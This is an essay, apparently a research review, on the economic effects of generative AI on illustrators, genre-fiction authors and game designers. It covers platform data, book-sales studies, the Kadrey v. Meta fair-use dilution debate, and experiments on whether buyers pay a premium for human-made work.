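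Comic artists were the comparison group. A comic has to show the same character with the same hair and clothes from one panel to the next, and the software of 2022 often changed such details between pictures. In November 2022, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 percent of new comics. Uploads by illustrators and comic artists had moved together until October. After that, illustrators posted about 10 percent less than they would have if they had kept pace with the comic artists.

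The fall was larger for illustrators who mostly linked their posts to sites where they sold something (about 14 percent) and for the 1 percent who posted most (about 15 percent). The less active half posted about 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped some less experienced people with sketches or details, though they call this speculative. Earlier studies found falls of 21 to 38 percent, but they followed popular or highly productive artists, so they probably overstated the effect on artists in general.

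An artist can upload less without losing customers. The study's closest measure of demand is the bookmark, which a viewer uses to save a picture to a personal collection. After the release, each illustration made without AI attracted roughly 30 percent fewer new bookmarks a month than it would have if illustrations had kept pace with comics. Some of that gap could come from viewers who tired of AI pictures and turned to comics, which would have raised bookmarks for comics. But viewers still saved AI illustrations, which averaged 63 bookmarks a month in their first few months online, compared with 75 for other illustrations. Newcomers who used AI also posted about 15 illustrations a month, roughly ten times as many as an established illustrator.

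To test whether competition was the cause, the economists compared franchises. Most art on Pixiv shows characters from existing games and series, such as Pokémon, and AI users flooded some of these much more than others. For each franchise, the economists calculated an index by dividing the number of AI illustrations that newcomers posted per month after the release by the number of illustrations that everyone had posted per month before it. If artists had been posting 1,000 Pokémon illustrations a month and newcomers then added 300 AI ones, the index would be 0.3.

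Bookmarks fell much more where this index was high. Each increase of 0.1 in the index was associated with about 11 percent fewer bookmarks per illustration, after accounting for changes in comics from the same franchise. The link with uploads was much weaker, at about 1.5 percent for each 0.1, and could be due to chance. Competition from AI therefore explains the drop in bookmarks better than the drop in uploads.

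Artists may also have stopped posting out of anger, or for fear that someone would train a model on their work. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art sites. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI pictures. In their posts they worried about both copyright and losing work. Something similar may have happened on the stock site, where Goldberg and Lam found that production without AI had already fallen by about 14 percent in the six months between the announcement and the start of the new policy. Such withdrawals reduce the supply of human work, but they aren't evidence that buyers preferred generated images.

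The Pixiv illustrators who faced the most AI pictures also changed what they drew. Among the most exposed 15 percent, the descriptive tags most popular with AI users had made up about a fifth of all tags used, and this share fell by about two percentage points. Illustrators in the most crowded franchises began to draw characters from more franchises, presumably to avoid depending on one that AI users might flood. Both changes were small, and part of the change in tags may have happened anyway, because people who have used something unusually often tend to drift back toward the average.

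### Jobs and pay

Official statistics suggest much less disruption for artists. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) used data from 2017 to 2024 to compare American artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the others through 2023, and in some calculations they rose slightly. The results for employment were mixed, with some calculations showing slower growth in the more exposed occupations in 2023.

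Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* is a weak test of what image generators do to illustrators, because it measures exposure to language models. Among the occupations listed, music directors and composers score highest, at about 0.70, and dancers lowest, at 0.04. An illustrator's drawing could be very exposed to image generators without adding much to this score. The national figures also include many people whom buyers of stock images never hire, such as actors, choreographers and film producers, so a steep fall in work for a few thousand illustrators could easily go unnoticed in the average.

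Makridis found that artists in occupations exposed to AI worked longer hours from 2022 to 2024. Their earnings rose in 2023, but part of that increase disappeared the next year. If both estimates are right, some of these artists may have been earning less per hour. Makridis remains optimistic but concedes in *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that the earnings estimates are imprecise and cover only the early days of the technology.

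More recent reports are more pessimistic. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an analysis that found 200,000 fewer creative and media jobs in the United States than when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. That total includes jobs lost for any reason, so it isn't enough to support the headline's claim about AI.

Many illustrators say they have lost work to AI. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) describes a British survey of 549 illustrators by the Association of Illustrators. In it, 46 percent said they had lost at least one job because the client chose AI, and more than half said their income had fallen. The association also found "tighter budgets", according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). This suggests that some illustrators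 are being paid less for the work they keep, which the stock-image study could not have detected.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe, for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. 80 percent thought they were competing with AI, and 54 percent said it had reduced their income. The researchers recruited largely through one author's contacts and social media, and they acknowledge that people with strong complaints were probably more likely to respond. Their sample is unusual, since 85 percent never used generative AI at work, while about a quarter of the artists in Makridis's data used AI frequently.

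The artists' comments still show how much depends on the client. One illustrator said publishers strictly forbade AI but advertisers were using it more and more. Another had gained customers who wanted handmade work. Several had received AI pictures from clients as a starting point for their own work.

### Which pictures resemble the plain portrait?

Most people who sat for a daguerreotype wanted an accurate likeness and didn't much care who made it. The nearest equivalent today is probably the generic stock picture. Someone who searches for "tennis ball" wants any decent picture of a tennis ball and is unlikely to look up the photographer. Many of these customers chose the generated picture when it cost the same.

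Fan art is a less obvious case. A fan who wants a picture of Pikachu also wants a likeness, in this case of a character whose appearance is already settled. A cheap personal commission often serves the same purpose, and most of the new orders on Mihuashi were for such commissions. But some fans pay every month to see more of a particular artist's work, so they have a reason to stay with that artist that most miniaturists' customers lacked.

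Comic artists were in a position more like that of the engravers, who kept their trade until printers found a way to print photographs on a press. Comic artists were similarly protected by a technical obstacle, because the software had trouble drawing a character the same way twice. The Pixiv data end in March 2023, so they can't show how long that protection lasted.

The stock site banned AI-generated news and brand pictures, so its sales records don't show whether customers would have accepted them. A newspaper that needs a photograph of a particular factory on a particular day has good reason to refuse a generated one, just as someone who wanted to know what Paris looked like had no use for a generated street.

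In stock images, buyers seem to have gained while artists working without AI lost. Buyers had more to choose from, and the new images scored about 10 percent higher on a measure of how much they resembled pictures that had sold well. But Goldberg and Lam think the large number of AI images also made good non-AI ones harder to find, which would offset some of the buyers' gain. On Mihuashi, both buyers and artists may have gained, at least for a few months. Pixiv's viewers got far more pictures, but fewer from the illustrators they already knew, and nobody has measured whether they were happier.

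Artists could share in the buyers' gain by taking up the software, as some miniaturists took up the camera, but few on Pixiv did. Fewer than one in 200 established artists switched mainly to AI, and illustrators who joined after NovelAI's release made about 90% of the AI pictures. These figures would miss an artist who used AI only for a first sketch, but most people selling or showing generated pictures there had not been drawing before.

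## Does generated text lower what human-written books earn?

The scarcity that helped paintings keep their value gives books little protection. A painter can sell an original, and a photographer can promise to print only ten copies, but few novelists could live on either kind of sale. Collectors pay for manuscripts and first editions, but an ordinary reader gets the same novel from any copy.

### Cheap copying and cheap writing

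De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024) note in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* that books are costly to create but easy to copy. Another copy of an ebook costs almost nothing to make, but copyright lets the author charge for it to recover the cost of writing. Generative AI cuts the cost of writing but leaves the already low cost of copying unchanged.

Cheap copies of a book can help its author. Nagaraj and Reimers found in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works* that sales of physical books rose when Google's book-scanning project made digital copies free, partly because readers discovered books that way. But a reader who finds a generated romance has no such reason to buy the human-written romances that compete with it.

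Engraving is a closer precedent for books than oil painting, because engravings and novels are both expensive to make but cheap to copy. Generative AI lowers the cost of making a novel, as the half-tone screen did for printed images.

A photographer could offer an engraver's customers the picture they wanted, but someone using AI can only offer readers a different novel from the one they wanted. A different novel won't satisfy someone waiting for the next book in a particular series, but it may satisfy someone who reads three romances a week and wants another of the same kind. Generated text should therefore lower authors' earnings most in genres with many such readers.

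### Fourteen thousand novels

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked for that damage among self-published romances, thrillers, fantasies and other genre fiction on Amazon. They randomly sampled 14,419 ebooks published between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out titles that had hardly sold. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026.

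The researchers ran the full text of each book, chapter by chapter, through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a passage. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of its passages. None of the books included a disclosure about whether they contained AI text. The table gives each group's share of the market, counting sales from pre-orders to 90 days after release.

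| Passages flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to a quarter | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

A book with substantial AI text therefore earned about half as much, on average, as a book with none. The pattern is the same with a cutoff of 10 or 50 percent, although the number of books that count as having substantial AI text changes.

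Some books earned far more than the low average. The best-selling book with substantial AI text brought in $643,000 in a year, and eight titles under one author's name brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon took its share. Other producers relied on publishing many books. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report on a writer known as Coral Hart, who released more than 200 romances under 21 names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. That averages fewer than 250 copies per book, which would be a poor return on months of writing but may be a good one on a few hours.

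Books with substantial AI text also took a growing share of the sample's sales, from almost none in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the spring of 2026.

### How dilution works

*Dilution* is a fall in earnings per work when sellers add works faster than buyers increase their spending. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of sampled books that sold at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book fell to 8.9/19.2, or about 46 percent of its starting level. The number of copies sold grew only 7.3-fold, so the average price of a copy rose by about a fifth. Revenue per book fell because each book sold fewer copies on average, whereas portrait photographers had cut their prices.

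Those multiples exaggerate the problem, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. Every book was new in the first quarter, but three years later most were older titles whose sales had presumably slowed. Suppose 100 books came out every quarter, and each earned $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter, the number of books selling would have grown 13-fold and revenue only 3.4-fold, even though each new book still earned $100.

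A fairer test compares books at the same age. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale, then compared books released in 2023 with those released in 2025. Revenue per selling book fell in six of the eight genres, and in seven when they counted only books with no detected AI text.

The result for books without AI text is the important one, because average earnings per book can fall even when no existing writer earns less. Suppose ten novels earn $100 each, and then ten generated novels come out and earn $20 each. If readers spent that $200 on top of what they were already spending, the first ten novels still earn $100 each, and the average for all twenty falls to $60. If half of the $200 came out of the first ten novels' sales, those novels now earn $90 each, and the average falls to $55. The two averages are so close that they barely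 show whether the human-written books lost sales.

### Did the AI books cause the fall?

The study compares books from different years, and factors other than AI may have changed between them. Revenue per book rose for all three groups in 2024 and fell in 2025, although AI text was spreading throughout. Something besides AI must have affected earnings in 2024, and it may have affected them in 2025 too.

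Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that a general slump would have hit every genre. In the group that combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, which AI text reached latest and least, average revenue from books without AI text rose by 35 percent. This evidence is helpful, but it comes from only one of eight genres. If fantasy became more popular during those years, the figures would look the same.

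Another comparison shows that AI books were competitive enough to reach the top of the rankings, but it doesn't show that any particular novelist earned less. The researchers listed the 25 top-ranked books in their sample for each genre and week. Where few new releases contained substantial AI text, books with none held about 88 percent of these places, compared with about 63 percent where many did. But this share would tend to fall as AI text became more common in a genre, even if the 25 books were picked at random.

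The detector could also misclassify books. According to its published error rates, it wrongly flags only 0.04 percent of human texts and misses only 0.14 percent of AI texts. But a single flagged passage excludes a book from the "no AI text" group. If the 0.04 percent rate applied to each passage, a human-written novel divided into 200 passages would have about an 8 percent chance of landing in the middle group by mistake and almost no chance of landing in the top group.

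AI books that detectors miss would weaken the argument more. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in book reviews, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. If writers had become better at disguising generated text by 2025, some poorly selling AI books would be counted as human-written and lower that group's average. The published error rates suggest this effect is small, but they come from test texts rather than novels whose authors wanted to avoid detection.

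The fall in revenue is probably real for this market, and AI books are a plausible cause of part of it, but the study can't show how much. The sales data came from a large publisher, whose industry has a stake in the answer, and they are confidential, so other researchers can't easily check the calculations. The sample leaves out nonfiction, books published before 2023 and nearly everything from traditional publishers, so it provides little evidence about the income of an established novelist with a publishing contract.

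### What readers gained

The increase in books appears less harmful in Reimers and Waldfogel's (2026) study of the whole Amazon ebook market, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to 300,000 in late 2025, and more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Most of these books had few readers, and Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI books made readers only modestly better off. Authors who were already publishing released more books, and their output of books without AI text held steady.

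*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the paper's May 2026 version, gives a fuller account. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of ratings a book had received, which tracks sales closely, and adjusted it for the book's age. They ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 random titles through the same detector. Among books in the same category and month, those with AI text received about 61 percent fewer ratings than those without it. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

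The number of new books grew fastest in nonfiction. The busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and about three times as many romances. Travel books were also the most likely to contain AI text. Generated pictures do worst where people want facts. People buy travel guides for facts too, but they can't check them until the trip.

Much of the gap in ratings between AI books and other books came from differences between their authors. Over 40 percent of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent for authors already publishing by then. Among the earlier authors, the less successful ones used AI more. When the economists compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained. If weaker authors were moving to AI, the authors still writing without it should have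 been stronger on average, and their revenue per book should have risen. That makes the fall in revenue that Chakrabarty and colleagues found harder to dismiss.

To estimate what readers gained, Reimers and Waldfogel used a *nested logit*, a standard model of people who choose one of many similar products or buy nothing. Each book has a weight, *w*, that reflects its appeal, and *W* is the sum of all the weights. When new books make up a small part of everything people might buy, the model comes down to roughly this:

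total sales ∝ *W*^(1 − σ)

sales of one book ∝ *w* × *W*^(−σ)

The number σ measures how readily readers swap one book for another. At 0, a new book takes no sales from existing ones, and at 1, every sale of a new book replaces a sale of another.

The economists took σ = 0.443 from their earlier research and found that AI books raised *consumer surplus* by about 7 percent in 2025. Consumer surplus is the difference between what books are worth to readers and what readers pay, and in this model it grows by almost the same percentage as total sales. For sales to grow by 7 percent, the AI books must have raised *W* by about 13 percent. The second formula implies that each human-written book released that year sold about 5 percent fewer copies than it would have without the AI books.

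| σ | Gain to readers in 2025 | Implied loss of sales per human-written book |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 3% |
| 0.443 | 7.2% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 9% |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the model's assumptions, not measured. But they show that readers can gain while authors lose, and that both the gain and the loss depend on the same number. In the middle case, just over two-fifths of the AI books' sales replaced sales of human-written books, compared with about a quarter in the latest stock-image estimates.

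The gain to readers is uncertain. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel projected that AI might raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half in the long run, whereas the 7 percent refers to a single year's books. In the May version, they could also separate books with AI text from those without, so they didn't attribute all the growth in releases to AI.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number and popularity of human-written books stayed about the same, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that those books earned less. A 5 percent loss would be hard to see in the ratings. Genre fiction may also have lost more income than other kinds of book, because its readers buy often and choose among many similar titles. An author can also keep publishing at the same rate for years while earning less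 per book, especially if writing was never their main source of income.

### *Kadrey v. Meta*

American courts are now debating whether dilution matters in law. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for copying their books to train its Llama language models. Meta relied on *fair use*, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. To decide whether it applies, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market.

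In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria reluctantly ruled for Meta. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarises his treatment of the last fair-use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. He considered three kinds of harm. He found that Llama didn't reproduce enough of the authors' text to replace their books, and that the authors had no right to a monopoly on licensing books for training. The third kind of harm was that people would use the model to produce huge numbers of competing books, none of which copied the originals. He thought this harm would vary with the type of work.

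Chhabria took the third argument seriously. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Bloomberg Industry Group, 2026) reports that he wrote it "can't be right" to call such copying fair merely because the competing works don't infringe. But the plaintiffs had hardly argued the point. *From Input to Impact* (Winters and Mechling, 2025) quotes him as saying that any "meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" would have let their case continue.

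Judge William Alsup, in the same district, had rejected the idea two days earlier in a case against Anthropic. He held that competition from books that don't infringe is not a harm copyright law recognises, as Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains. The Copyright Office has sided with Chhabria on this question.

Both sides accept that anyone may write a new romance to compete with an old one. They disagree about whether a court may consider that competition when it decides if copying the old book to build the software was fair. Supporters of considering it say the copying made so many competing books possible, while opponents say copyright has never protected an author from rivals. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, agree with the supporters.

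The largest legal dispute over the theory is in New York, where newspapers, publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that outside groups have filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that if readers choose AI-assisted romances over *Bridgerton*, the author of *Bridgerton* has no right to keep those romances off the market. The Association of American Publishers warns that its members could lose revenue and visibility.

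In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) objects that dilution is a collective harm, which individual rights are poorly suited to address. Even if AI books lowered the revenue of human-written romances as a group, it would be hard to show that copying one writer's novel caused any measurable part of the loss. Sag accepts that more indirect substitution for an author's expression may count in some circumstances.

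No appeals court has settled the question. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal-research company that had trained its search engine on a competitor's summaries of court decisions. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) calls this the first federal appeal to address AI training. But Ross's product competed directly with the one it had copied from, and the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

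The *Kadrey* authors asked to appeal immediately, but in July 2026 Chhabria told them to wait until related cases could be appealed together in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). He has scheduled the first trial in those cases, for Entrepreneur Media's suit against Meta, for May 3, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

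Authors now have the sort of evidence that was missing in 2025, but it doesn't closely fit their cases. Chakrabarty and colleagues identified passages that an AI system probably wrote, but not which company's system wrote them. Successful AI books shared more rare phrases with earlier books than successful books without AI text did. The researchers counted a phrase as rare if it had at least five words and appeared in no more than five other books and nowhere in a huge collection of web pages. Such phrases covered 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books and 38 percent in the top 50 with no AI text. The figure was 19 percent in prizewinning and shortlisted fiction, so most of the difference is between genre fiction and literary fiction. The measure can't show that anyone copied from a particular book.

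The authors suing OpenAI include George R. R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, whose best-known novels came out long before ChatGPT. To prove dilution, they would need to show that sales of those books fell because readers bought generated ones instead. The Amazon study didn't measure this effect, because it followed newly released books, nearly all of them self-published.

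## Will buyers pay more because a person made it?

None of the Amazon novels in that sample came with a disclosure about whether they contained generated text, so their sales can't show whether readers would pay extra for a human author. To find out, researchers have to tell buyers whether a person or an AI made a work and then see how much they offer for it.

In 1899 the American economist Thorstein Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon with a machine-made copy in base metal. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* explains that he thought people would value the handmade spoon more once they knew which it was, even if the two looked the same. A *human-made premium* is the extra amount people pay for something because they know a person made it. Veblen thought buyers largely wanted to display their wealth, which has more to do with an *exclusivity premium*, the extra amount people pay for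 something because others cannot have it. An oil painting may earn both premiums, but a novelist's ebook could earn only the first, and a generated picture printed only once could earn only the second.

### Why richer buyers might want human work

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas relies on both premiums to make a forecast for the whole economy. He supposes that AI makes most goods cheap, so the same income buys more and people are richer in real terms. Doubling their food or furniture again would add little to their lives, so they spend a growing share of their money on things that others want and can't have, and on services whose value depends on who provides them. A machine can't take over this work without removing part of what people are paying for. Spending and jobs therefore move to what Imas calls the *relational sector*, which includes art and craft but also teaching, nursing and hospitality.

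Imas points to farming as a precedent. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now, although Americans eat at least as much. Machines made food cheap, so it took up a smaller part of household budgets. People also grew richer and wanted different things, which economists call an *income effect*. According to Imas, a 2021 paper by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attributes over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors to income effects and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

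That finding supports the first half of the argument, that people buy different things as they get richer. But the sectors are farming, manufacturing and services, and services include banking and telephone calls as well as concerts. So the 75 percent doesn't show that richer people want human-made things in particular.

Imas uses household budgets as evidence on whether people will pay for human contact. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. These involve more human contact than groceries, but they also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the figures how much people pay for the contact itself.

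Imas is also director of AGI economics at the AI developer Google DeepMind. In June 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that economists lack the data on consumer demand that such forecasts need. He accepts that workers' share of total income may fall, and argues only that it will remain substantial. Nearly 50 million Americans work in the sectors he has in mind, but most of them have jobs such as nursing, teaching and waiting tables. He could therefore be right about the economy as a whole even if most illustrators lose their work.

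### Trammell's objection

The economist Philip Trammell agrees that people might go on paying for human work even if machines could do everything. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he calls a concert a *human-intrinsic* good, because employing human performers is part of what makes it a concert. He shows how a mild taste for such goods could matter a great deal:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

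Here *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. But the number of machines can grow while the number of people can't, so eventually one more machine-made good adds almost no satisfaction. If *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect the value of one more good or service, human services take 9 percent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 percent when *K* is 5 and 99 percent when *K* is 10.

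Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because machines will also supply new kinds of goods. In a comment on Imas's essay, he grants that since the Dark Ages the rich have spent a larger share on artisanal goods than the poor have. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost none of their income on human performers, because inventors kept giving them other things to buy. He therefore thinks the spending of today's billionaires is a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are rich, just as a medieval lord's budget would be a poor guide to a modern American's.

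Imas replied that performers are too narrow an example, since care, education and hospitality are already large parts of the economy. He added that medieval lords had no cheap machine-made goods to turn down, while rich people today have plenty of them and still pay for human service. In his view, artisans lost customers because most households were too poor to refuse a much cheaper shirt or chair, and demand for craft can recover once incomes rise. The revival of the portrait miniature in the 1890s fits this account, though it seems to have produced few full-time jobs.

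The reply shows that people still have a taste for human work even with the machines we have now. Trammell argues that better machines may still draw people away from human work, and we can't rule that out from what people spend today.

He also argues that human work takes up the buyer's time. Suppose an hour with a human performer is worth 1, including any premium for the performer's being human, and an hour of machine-made entertainment is worth *N*. Once *N* rises above 1, a person who cares only about the total value of their hours will spend none of them with the performer, even if the ticket is free. This seems a bigger threat to novelists than to painters, because a novel takes hours that the reader could spend on something else, while a painting can hang on the wall for years and take up hardly any of its owner's time.

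Trammell lists historical artefacts among the things that will stay scarce without anyone's labour. If richer buyers want pictures that nobody else can have, they may bid up the price of a Klimt, and the money will go to its owner rather than to a working painter.

### The price of keeping others out

The best evidence for the exclusivity premium comes from Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. They propose that people value a thing partly for their own use and partly because somebody else wants it more and can't get it:

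value = own taste + α × (excluded person's taste − own taste)

The second part counts only if the excluded person wants the thing more than the buyer does, and α measures how much the buyer cares about that. Suppose a T-shirt is worth $3 to the buyer and $7 to a stranger who isn't allowed to buy it. If α is 0.5, the buyer will pay $5, which is $3 plus half of the $4 difference.

To test the idea, the two economists offered 118 people at a university a T-shirt they could not easily get elsewhere. Each person wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered more bought the shirt at the drawn price, so nobody could gain by giving a false figure. In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from buying. The median offer from those who could still buy was $5, compared with $2.50 when everyone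 could.

The effect was smaller for art. In an online study with 100 people, the median offer for a print of a painting by one of the economists rose from $4 to $6 when 40 of the participants would be barred from getting one. Imas's essay calls this another near-doubling, but the published increase is 50%.

In another experiment with the same print, participants learned whether three other people wanted it more or less than they did. Offers rose by an average of 68 cents as the number of people who might be excluded went from one to three, but only if the others wanted the print more. Scarcity therefore adds value only when other people want the work and can't have it, so an unknown artist can't earn much of a premium just by printing a single copy. That may be why small editions don't protect the value of photographs that few collectors want.

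These experiments didn't vary who had made the product. Imas varied this in later work with Graelin Mandel, which he summarises in his essay. People bid for physical art prints after reading descriptions that gave AI a larger or smaller role. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas thinks people see AI-generated pictures as endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller promises about the number of copies.

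If both kinds of print fetched $10 when there were many copies, the only copy would fetch $14.40 if a person made it and $12.10 if AI did. Imas's summary doesn't state whether the two kinds had the same starting price, so the 44% and 21% increases don't give the full premium for human-made work. They show that exclusivity adds less value when AI made the print. Anyone can copy an ebook or a brochure picture, so making one with AI would lose little of that value.

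Some collectors have nevertheless paid a great deal for exclusive machine-made art. Fortune (2024) reports that a portrait of the computing pioneer Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold at Sotheby's for over $1 million, against an estimate of $120,000 to $180,000. Botto, an AI artist that makes money largely through auctions, had earned $6 million by early 2025, according to The Art Newspaper (2025). Both projects have human founders with a story to tell. Some buyers probably also wanted an early example of something new, so later robot portraits may sell for less.

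### What people say and what they pay

People consistently say they prefer human work. In *Humans Versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures, some of them labeled as human-made. Participants rated the pictures higher when the label credited a person, including on how much they seemed to be worth. Because all the pictures were AI-generated, better human work can't explain the difference. But participants only rated the pictures and didn't have to buy any.

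Later research found the same bias in other fields. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. The effect persisted when they tried several ways of reducing it. According to the headline of a ProMarket (2026) article, consumers prefer AI songs until they learn that AI made them. MIT Sloan describes a study that offers a different interpretation of the bias. Participants liked work more when they learned that a person had made it, but didn't like AI work less when they learned its source.

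Human work may even gain from comparison with AI work. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* used 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations of their styles. People generally couldn't tell which were which. Participants thought more highly of art labelled as human-made when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made. Columbia Business School suggests that artists may be able to protect their prices by drawing attention to the difference. If people paid as they rated, this would be the premium in the first section's worked example, where cheap portraits made handmade ones worth a fifth more.

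Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured ratings and payments in the same experiment. They gave 654 Americans a short biography of the writer Jason Brown and the first half of a story in his style. GPT-4 had written the story, but only half of the participants knew that. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text, to read the end. A random draw decided which of these offers counted and how much money or typing time the ending would require.

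Readers who knew AI had written the story rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity. But their average offer differed from the other group's by 0.2 cents, about 1 percent, and they were willing to work for almost as long. Over a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no detectable difference to those participants' offers either.

This result rules out a large premium better than a small one. Readers who rated the story higher also offered more for the ending. Based on that relationship, the label's effect on ratings would have lowered offers by only about 1.3 cents, or 7 percent, which is within the study's margin of error. Participants had also read half the story before they made an offer. A reader choosing between two unopened books might care more about who wrote them.

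An experiment with pictures produced a similar result. In *Valuing AI Art* (2024), Lane, Pickard and Walker planned laboratory auctions of human-made and AI-generated art, using only images whose source people couldn't identify. Their 2025 paper on the experiment, *No silver lining*, reports "consumer indifference between human and AI production". The plan for a larger follow-up, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), still predicted that people would bid less for prints and haiku mugs if they knew that AI had supplied the picture or the poem.

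### A market for one-minute games

In *Creative destruction* (October 2026), Conlon and Schwardmann reported the most detailed test so far. They ran three studies with 1,025 Americans, who designed computer games, bought them, or did both.

The 296 people in the first study each designed three games. They started with a plain black-and-white game, such as a simple version of Tetris, and sent three messages to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the game after each one. The designers supplied the ideas and judgement, while AI wrote the code. For the competing games, another AI model sent the same coding agent a single message and couldn't try out the result or ask for changes, so the rules favoured the human designers.

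The same people then acted as buyers. They tried a new game and the plain game it was based on, then said how much they would pay to play the new one for at least a minute. As in the T-shirt experiment, a random price determined whether they bought it. The designer of a human-made game received whatever the buyer had offered. Buyers offered an average of $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones.

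At equal prices, the premium for human-made games would have had to reach 27 percent to close that gap. Conlon and Schwardmann tested for a premium by telling some buyers whether each game came from "another participant who worked with an AI" or from "an AI on its own". The AI games led by about 12 cents among buyers who weren't told and 7 cents among those who were, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

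They then hired 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, and recruited 549 new buyers who had not designed anything. These buyers rated the professionals' games higher than the amateurs', but offered less for them than for AI games. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money didn't help. Across the combined studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for AI games without labels and 6.0 cents more with them.

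Buyers noticed the labels and remembered them correctly for 93 percent of games. Without labels, they couldn't tell whether a person or AI had designed a game. In the third study, they estimated a 59 percent chance that a person had designed the unlabelled AI games, and a 58 percent chance for the unlabelled human games.

The published figures imply a margin of error of about 6 cents on the effect of the labels, so the study could have missed a human-made premium of up to 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what buyers offered for a human-designed game. That is close to the premium in the worked example, but here it would have done little more than bring the human designers level with AI.

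The labels also limit the result, because both mentioned AI, and Raj and colleagues found that people mark work down even when AI only helped. The experiment included no hand-coded game, so it couldn't test whether buyers would pay more for one. It does show that buyers placed no detectable extra value on a stranger's guidance of an AI system, which is relevant to the many artists and programmers who now work that way.

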